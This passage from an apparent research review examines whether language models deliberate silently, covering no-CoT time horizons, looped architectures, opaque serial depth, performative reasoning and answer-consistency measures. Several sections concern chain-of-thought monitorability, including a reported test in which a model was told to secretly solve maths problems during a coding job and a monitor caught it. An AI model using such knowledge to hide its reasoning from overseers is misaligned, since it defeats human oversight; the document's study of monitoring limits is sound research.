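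How many of these correct answers did the models reach by deliberating? Suppose a model solves a share d of the questions by working through the steps and gets a share g of the rest right by luck. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = d + (1 − d) g

The questions were designed so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. With g = 0.05 and an accuracy of 60%, d is about 0.58, so about 97% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct two-hop answers were deliberated. For Claude Opus 4 on three hops, with an accuracy of 7%, d is only 0.02, and most of the correct answers could be luck. The calculation ignores partial shortcuts, such as narrowing the answer down to a few likely candidates, which would raise g. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy figure is also somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be turned off, and a few responses may have involved reasoning that the service didn't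 return.

Even the 97% applies only to questions built in this way. A customer's question has no known guessing rate, and its facts may often appear together in training data. A single question can also give a misleading impression of a model. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler when asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. It scored 36% on a larger set of similar questions.

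Retrieving facts from memory seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table of possible values for every hop, and repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

### Measuring silent work in human minutes

Counting hops is useful only for multi-hop questions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff's summary of their group's June 2026 paper *Think Fast*, instead measures tasks by how long they take a person. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time when it has to answer without written reasoning.

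The group tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included maths, coding, general knowledge and the use of tools. For some questions they had records of how long people took, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the time. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

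Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and s sets how steeply the curve falls. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

GPT-5.5's time horizon without written reasoning, h, was about three minutes. Across models, this horizon had doubled every 373 days on average since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Horizons for agents allowed to write out their reasoning had doubled about twice as fast.

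Human minutes are an awkward measure of deliberation. A person may need three minutes to look up a fact that a model recalls in one step, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. Their second measure avoids part of this problem. They had o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and recorded the smallest number of reasoning tokens that led to a correct answer. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, meaning that without writing any reasoning, it could answer about half the questions that took o3-mini that many tokens. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 went through the same steps, but it shows that a model can leave out a lot of written work and still answer correctly.

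### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large increase in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the earlier rate of one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about three years. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

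The *Think Fast* researchers also ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left little to fit a curve to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that the raw fit on the short-answer tasks gave h = 150 minutes and s = 0.276. Taken literally, those values imply that Astra, without writing anything down, would solve about a quarter of problems that take a person 96 hours. To get a more plausible curve, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon then fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

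The upper end of that range depends on the made-up zeros. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably somewhere above 8 minutes. Even that may be too simple, because Astra's abilities are so uneven. The 16 benchmarks that gave usable horizons of their own ranged from 15 seconds, for KenKen number puzzles, to 2.6 hours. Their median was two to three minutes, about the same as the overall figure for GPT-5.5, but it leaves out the benchmarks where Astra did best. Across all 37 benchmarks, Astra outscored GPT-5.5 by an average of 19.5 percentage points. On a test of causal reasoning, Astra scored 100%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5.

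A smaller experiment shows performance on individual questions more clearly. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, for 540 samples per model. The prompts told the models not to reason, and the service reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

One question starts from Albert Einstein and ends with a chemical element. The model has to find Einstein's birthplace (Ulm), then the longest river through it (the Danube), then the last national capital on the river's way to the sea (Belgrade). Three steps remain. The model has to identify the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani left the final answers out of the post so that future models wouldn't learn them. Other versions of the question start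 further along the chain:

| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, even though Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact. This suggests that its answers depended on the earlier steps at least some of the time, because the starting point would make no difference if Astra only associated the end of the question with the element. A partial shortcut is still possible. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could guess the name without identifying the Danube.

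On the longest version, Astra was right four times out of 20, which is not far above what guessing would achieve. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a blind guess among the matching elements would be right about one time in seven. The results for the shorter versions are far above that level, though the gap between 62% and 70% could easily be chance. The same prompt produced both right and wrong answers, all with zero reasoning tokens. A single correct reply doesn't show whether the model followed the full chain, took a partial shortcut or guessed.

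Astra and Sol each failed all 20 attempts to decode a short message in a letter cipher when given one worked example. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

### Memorised answers, better training or loops?

Memorisation could explain part of the 30.9-minute figure. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, solved 80–90% of problems from several well-known older maths collections, including past AIME contests, without writing out any reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to difficulty. A model that worked the problems out should do worse on the harder ones.

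Memorisation can't explain the whole jump. Subramani suspected memorisation at first, but dropped that view after Astra answered newly invented questions. *Think Fast* keeps its datasets off the public internet. It also found that 500 filler tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by 12 percentage points, from 77%. The extra room for computation should have made little difference if Astra had memorised the answers. But just ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming by 14 points, so a change in score after adding filler isn't a clean test of deliberation.

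Another possible cause is that Astra is a looped model, which runs the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers would, so the model may need fewer written steps. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping doesn't itself suppress visible reasoning.

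News that Astra uses loops alarmed safety researchers, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), and OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited its use of loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops, but OpenAI hasn't published the number.

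OpenAI explains the jump differently. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the gains without written reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some evidence supports this: GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro perform very differently on two-hop questions, while the depth of open models, at least, has barely changed in recent years. In the system card, OpenAI also states that it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause a related change, Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought. This does not rule out an effect of architecture on what Astra can do without a chain of thought.

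Subramani finds OpenAI's explanation unsatisfying, because some mechanism must let Astra take more steps without writing them down, and thinks loops may be that mechanism. A second pass through the early layers gives the network another chance to look up a fact stored there. This is how looping fixed the two-step failures in Zhang and colleagues' small network.

A modest increase in depth might also lengthen the no-CoT horizon more than expected. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long, compared with the 8.6-fold increase from Sol to Astra. But the estimate comes from experiments with several confounders, loops probably help less than new layers do, and OpenAI hasn't said how much deeper Astra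 is than Sol. Better training and loops most likely both contributed. OpenAI could test this by running Astra with fewer loops, but outsiders can't.

Anyone interpreting a bare answer mainly needs to distinguish memorisation from the other two explanations, better training and loops, which both allow a model to deliberate without text. When Claude Sonnet solved two problems from the 2025 AIME with about ten billed tokens each, Moon treated this as a sign of recall. Recall is a reasonable explanation for a model with a horizon of about three minutes, because the contest allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. If Astra did the same, the low token count would be much weaker evidence of recall, because a model with a horizon of half an hour might have worked the problems out.

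### What opaque serial depth limits

A calculation can only get so long before the model has to write some of it down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. "Serial" means that each operation needs the result of the one before it, so operations that run side by side don't add to the depth.

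Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a specific way to calculate it. Written tokens count as interpretable as long as the model originally learned to use them from human text, while internal states don't count. For a standard model, the depth is roughly

layers × (4 ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

The width is how many numbers each internal vector contains, and the context is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 64 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,504 basic operations. Doubling the context adds 64 operations, but running all the layers twice doubles the total to 11,008. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds a depth of 17,000. A model that fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything would have about 1,000 times the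 depth of a single pass.

A model that writes a long chain of thought has the same opaque depth as one that answers immediately, because each written token ends one hidden stretch and starts another. Any chain of dependent operations longer than that therefore has to go through text. OpenAI saw this in practice when it told Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a coding job, using problems that normally take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to all of its output and actions detected the work every time.

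Opaque serial depth is an upper bound, and a model may use very little of it. The figure doesn't measure how much a model does in parallel, how many facts it has memorised or how well training has taught it to use its layers. It can't distinguish a deliberated answer from a reflexive one, since the same network, with the same depth, can produce both. It also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are understandable. Redwood Research deliberately leaves the figure unchanged if a model's chain of thought becomes garbled during training, so that developers can calculate it before training starts.

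For looped models, even the bound depends on how the cache works. A language model caches intermediate results from earlier tokens so it can reuse them for later ones. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only what the same layer produced for earlier tokens. Some looped designs let an early loop read results that a later loop produced for a previous token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that hidden results could then pass from token to token, going through more layers each time, without ever becoming text. A limit of, say, three loops per token would no longer limit the depth of a whole response. OpenAI's public assurances about Astra don't specify how its cache works, or whether the stated depth applies to one token or to everything the model writes.

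## Does written reasoning show that the model deliberated?

A model can take several hidden steps to reach an answer it gives without explanation, and it can also write pages of reasoning after it has already settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answered a four-option question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". As soon as the prompt ended, a probe on the model's internal states gave option B a probability above 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

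Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the term doesn't imply deception. Training rewards these models for correct final answers, not for reporting when they have found one.

### Three ways to read the answer early

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer. They tried to predict the model's eventual answer, correct or not, at many points in each reasoning trace.

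One method was an attention probe, which combines the internal states of all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best probe predicted the final answer correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A probe that used only one token at a time was correct 32% of the time, not much better than guessing.

For forced early answering, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning, added an end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. This method doesn't require access to internal states, but it does require the raw reasoning text and the ability to cut it short, which most commercial services don't offer.

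The last method was a text-only monitor. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same partial reasoning and either named the option that DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS seemed likely to choose or replied "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor lagged far behind. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually.

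### The performativity rate

To put a number on this contrast, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the trace and smoothed the curves. They then compared the slopes in bins that each covered 5% of the trace:

performativity rate = average over bins of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 25% to 95%. The slopes are then 0.10 and 0.70 per full trace, and the rate is the difference, 0.60. The researchers also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

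| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The formula compares the slopes of the probe and monitor curves, so a rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of the reasoning was performative. A probe that stayed 40 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore shows that the two curves rose at a similar pace, though one may have stayed above the other.

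The contrast between the two tests is much weaker for GPT-OSS. Its traces have fewer steps, which makes the slopes noisier. The researchers trained all the probes on MMLU-Redux, and the one for GPT-OSS transferred poorly to GPQA-Diamond, where it was right only 51% of the time, compared with 68% for the one for DeepSeek-R1. But forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, put the two tests in the same order for both models.

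### What the text-only monitor missed

Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference. Its early failures on MMLU-Redux therefore show that the model had not yet shown a clear preference in writing. A monitor allowed to guess would probably have done better on easy questions, but only by answering them itself, which would reveal nothing about the model it was monitoring.

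Recall questions produce a large gap between the probe and the monitor because the model can retrieve the answer while it processes the prompt. The probe therefore performs near its best from the start, while the monitor can't detect the answer until the text has gone through the options and stated a choice. On a question that needs intermediate results, neither method can detect much at the start.

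The later part of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contributed little to its average accuracy. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder test, they saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU-Redux questions to four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights), 73% for the model with 32 billion weights, and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A large model may recall what a small one has to work out, even if the two write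 similar text.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smaller models are versions of Qwen2.5, not scaled-down copies of DeepSeek-R1, and many of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, possibly because of problems in training them. A small model that doesn't know the answer and guesses at the end will also have a probe curve much like that of a model that deliberated.

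### Can the answer be fixed before the reasoning begins?

Forecasting gives some of the clearest evidence that a model can write out its reasoning and still give the answer it would have given without it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict world events from news articles in its prompt. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to give its forecast immediately, and compared that forecast with the model's most common answer over ten runs with normal reasoning. The answers matched on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from another source. The model also stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning.

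Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

The 67% figure would be easier to interpret with a measure of how often the model's reasoned answers agree with one another. In the 8-billion version, the most common answer accounted for 66% of runs at the lowest temperature and only 30% at a much higher one. Some of the larger model's mismatches are therefore probably random variation, and the true share of forecasts fixed in advance could be higher than 67%. Forecasting may also be an unusually favourable case, because much of the task seems to be picking an answer out of the prompt. The smaller version was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only about 30% of the time when they didn't.

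Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the smaller model's text shows what its forecast depends on. They removed one article at a time and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. The model was much more likely to acknowledge the influence of fake articles that the researchers added. It adopted one without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions.

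Similar results come from models that were not trained for forecasting. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. However, brief flips to another answer and back were common, at about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so a single forced answer can mislead. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often go from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends.

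Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tried both to predict a model's answer and to change it. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUROC was lower on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, and written reasoning helped most on that task.

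When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal states toward the opposite answer, the models often switched and wrote reasoning to match. Sometimes they invented false facts, and sometimes they stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. This shows that a model can produce plausible reasoning for an answer imposed from outside. It is weaker evidence that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, because the researchers pushed at every token, which could have altered the reasoning too. The method also had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

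### Tasks where the answer appears only at the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, reached a different conclusion using 12 kinds of task. In one, Parity, the model has to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The researchers trained a model on these tasks and probed it as it counted. The probe predicted the answer correctly 49%, 51% and 51% of the time after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits, which is about chance, and 97% of the time after the last digit.

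On general knowledge questions, the probe did find an early signal, but the probe usually predicted the correct answer less well than the model did when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal is a coarse impression based on pattern matching, not the result of a plan the model has already carried out.

That comparison is less decisive than the Parity result. Xu and colleagues' probe reads one token at a time, an approach that worked badly for Boppana and colleagues, so it may have missed information that the model could use. Parity doesn't have this problem, because the model also does little better than chance when it answers without reasoning, so it clearly relies on the written count.

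The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. An answer tends to be readable early when the model could have given it without writing anything, and late when it couldn't. Xu and colleagues used this pattern to decide when to switch reasoning off, which they did if the probe strongly favoured one answer within the first five tokens. Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 16% of commonsense questions, 12% of MMLU questions, 1% of GPQA questions and no Parity questions, and its average accuracy barely changed.

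*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's answer. The researchers gave Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models growing portions of the models' own reasoning and forced an answer each time. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with all of it.

To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. Across GPQA-Diamond and a harder version of MMLU, the real reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens changed it by about four points at most. Reasoning from a different question raised it by at most three points and sometimes lowered it by as many as 18, while the model's own reasoning in scrambled order raised it by as many as 11. On average, then, the models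 were using the content of the text, and not merely benefiting from the extra computation of processing it.

### Could the model be checking its answer?

Text that follows an early answer may still be useful. Goodfire points out that if accuracy is all that matters, it can be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident. *Reasoning Theater* gives an example where this helped. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python code would output. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A monitor that stopped at 90% would have recorded the wrong answer as final.

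Checking an answer can make it deliberated even if the check doesn't change it. Suppose a model recalls that 17 × 23 is 391, then multiplies the numbers in writing and gets 391 again. The answer depended on the calculation if a different product would have led the model to change it. If the model would have answered 391 regardless, the calculation played no part in the answer, but the text would be the same.

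Telling them apart requires an experiment, such as putting a mistake in the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with a version that pointed to the opposite answer, the small models they tested often repeated the original answer. That suggests the text had little influence, but a model that detected the mistake and ignored it would behave the same way. The low correction rate in Sarfati and colleagues' study casts more doubt on the idea of checking, at least for forecasts, because a check that fixes only 4% of wrong answers is of little use.

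Written steps do seem to matter in some arithmetic. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how Olmo-3-7B adds multi-digit numbers. Probes could read the carries from the model's internal states, but replacing those states never produced the answer expected from a changed carry in 64 attempts. Dalton then blocked the model's access to selected parts of its own text. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carries disturbed later predictions more than blocking random statements did. A value may therefore be readable inside the model even when the answer depends more on the written copy.

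Methods for finding when a model reached its answer also have limits. *Drop the Act* (2026) notes that forced answering shows when a correct answer can be extracted, but not what caused that answer. A readout of the model's internal state can also lag behind its reasoning. In a derivation in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the readout detected the answer, 16, only when the model stated it, after the step that contained the inference.

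An early answer is also not necessarily reflexive. If Qwen2.5-7B had silently worked out the country and its capital before writing an explanation, the explanation would have been performative even though the answer was deliberated. This combination should become more common as models learn to do more without writing.

### What length, hedging and backtracking are worth

A long trace is poor evidence of deliberation. Much of its length may come after the answer has stopped changing, as in Datta and colleagues' experiment. Some of it reflects the form of the task, as in Parity, where a longer list of digits produces a longer count. Ballon and colleagues found that shorter traces were more often correct, probably because models write more when they struggle.

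Response length can still help predict whether an answer is right. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that token count was competitive with several other measures, with shorter responses more likely to be correct. But they also found that changes in the model's internal states distinguished correct from incorrect answers among responses of similar length, so length doesn't reflect everything that happens inside the model.

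Hedging and backtracking are somewhat more informative. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to label three kinds of turning point in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces: reconsiderations ("Hmm", "Let me reconsider"), sudden realizations and explicit corrections. They then compared the 215 traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout with the other 307.

| Turning points per step | Confident throughout | All other traces |
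|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The paper's abstract states that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal belief, but these figures support a weaker claim. Turning points were about twice as frequent in the less confident traces, some of which had low but steady confidence. If traces in both groups had the same number of steps, the less confident group, which makes up 59% of the traces, would contain about 76% of the turning points. A single "wait" therefore shifts the odds only modestly. Backtracking had the largest ratio, but it was so rare that its absence means little.

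Turning points in the written reasoning don't reliably match changes in the probe's confidence at the level of single steps. The researchers looked for turning points within ten steps of a 20% change in confidence. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as likely after such a change as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the two tests gave opposite results. Changing the window or the threshold also changed the pattern. A reader therefore can't assume that the model changed its mind at the point where it wrote that it did.

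GPT-OSS also produced 0.089 turning points per step on MMLU-Redux, more than twice DeepSeek-R1's 0.038, so a rate that is unusual for DeepSeek-R1 may be normal for GPT-OSS. Stated confidence is even less useful as a sign of deliberation, since Eternis-Forecaster gave nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned.

Backtracking is thus the best of these textual signals, but it mainly indicates that the model was uncertain, and an uncertain model can still guess without deliberating. Readers need the raw reasoning to count backtracking, since a summary may leave it out.

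## Does agreement between repeated answers show deliberation?

Customers who can't read a model's raw reasoning can send the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Agreement between the answers doesn't by itself show deliberation, because someone asked five times for the capital of France will give the same answer each time without working anything out. Agreement is better evidence of careful work when we already know that the problem was worked through each time, since someone who keeps getting the same result that way has probably solved it properly.

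### Repeating a prompt and sampling several chains

Resampling consistency is how often repeated runs of the same prompt give the same answer. If eight out of ten runs return 42, the consistency is 80%. Self-consistency is a method for improving answers by sampling several chains of thought and returning the most common final answer. The share of chains that agree serves as a measure of confidence.

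*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which prompts a model to write several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. With 40 chains per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers hypothesised that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistakes lead to different answers. But the method doesn't check for deliberation, because it counts only the answers and gives each one the same vote whether the model used the chain or ignored it.

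When a model answers in a single token without reasoning, every run carries out the same forward pass, apart from tiny rounding differences, and only the random draw at the end changes. Ten answers are ten draws from the same set of probabilities, so their agreement only estimates how probable the top answer was. When the model writes a chain of reasoning first, the runs soon diverge and may reach the answer in different ways. This is also true when a reasoning model's chains are hidden and the customer sees only the answers.

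### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count for numbers and option letters, but two free-text answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, which a language model can judge. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

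H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and words its reply differently each time. Seven replies mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. Entropy over the exact wordings is ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Entropy over the meanings, called semantic entropy, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. If all ten replies meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero.

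Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. A version that needs only the output text performed about as well as one that also uses token probabilities, so API customers can compute it. But they note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. It also can't separate recall from deliberation, since ten answers of "Canberra" score zero whether the model recalled them or worked them out.

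### Why agreement has several possible causes

A model may give the same answer repeatedly because it is reliably right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists several other causes, including a memorised rule of thumb, a misconception and a preference for options in a certain position. The table shows what to expect from the main ways of reaching an answer.

| How the model reaches the answer | Deliberated? | Likely agreement |
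|---|---|---|
| Firm recall of a fact, true or false | No | High |
| A shortcut it takes every time | No | High |
| Steps that reliably give the same result | Yes | High |
| A guess with no strong favourite | No | Low |
| Steps that go wrong in different places | Yes | Low |

GPT-6 Astra's results on Subramani's chain questions suggest that multi-step work can produce repeated answers that agree or repeated answers that differ. Astra was always right when the chain started from Belgrade but mostly wrong when it started from Einstein.

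Agreement between repeated answers can count for or against deliberation, depending on how many of the model's reflexive answers are recalled and how many are guessed, which an outsider rarely knows. Suppose a model gives a stable answer to 70% of the questions it works through, 90% of those it answers by recall and 30% of those it guesses. If half the reflexive answers are recall and half are guesses, 60% of them are stable, so a stable answer is only weak evidence for deliberation. If four in five are recall, 78% are stable, and a stable answer is weak evidence against deliberation.

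Researchers who look for leaked test questions in training data treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign of memorisation. According to *Generalization or Memorization* (2024), a model that keeps producing identical or very similar text has most likely memorised it. Its test takes 50 samples and counts how many nearly match the model's single most likely output.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, checked this on small models with 70 to 410 million weights, after training them on some of the test problems. The test worked only when training had made a model reproduce text almost word for word. For the largest model, it did clearly better than chance in just 7 of 27 conditions, while a measure based on token probabilities did so in 26. A model can therefore learn from a leaked problem and still give varied outputs. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*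 (2024) points out that the test can also raise false alarms on multiple-choice questions, where a model has few possible outputs.

If a model repeats a long solution almost word for word, it probably recalled the solution. If differently worded solutions end in the same answer, deliberation is more plausible, though the model could also be recalling the answer and writing a new explanation each time. Most API customers can't make this comparison because they don't see the model's chains of thought.

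### Temperature, caches and option order

Changing the temperature changes how often a model's answers agree, even though the model stays the same. For a one-token answer, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40% at a temperature of 1, the first answer's share rises to 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. Published studies have used temperatures from 0.5 to 1, so their agreement rates are not directly comparable. If a service fixes the temperature, its customers can't check how much of the agreement comes from that setting.

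Repeated answers can agree perfectly because of caching. Some applications store finished replies and return the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again, so the model runs only once. Prompt caching doesn't have this effect. It saves providers from processing the same input twice, but the model still samples a new answer.

On multiple-choice questions, some agreement between repeated answers comes from the order of the options. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, 50 times each in the original order and in two shuffled ones. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. A customer who repeats such a question can check for this by shuffling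 the options and comparing the content of the answers rather than their letters.

### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

If agreement meant that a model had reasoned well, models would rarely agree with themselves on wrong answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in two sets of trivia and science questions. They took the model's most likely answer, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and called the answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong.

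For Llama3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy distinguished ordinary errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Across four models and both sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for ordinary errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors follow partly from their definition, since answers that never vary have almost no entropy. The more informative result is that larger models made far fewer ordinary errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

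Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause for self-consistent errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Most of their questions are factual, so stable but false recall seems a likely explanation for many of these errors. The errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

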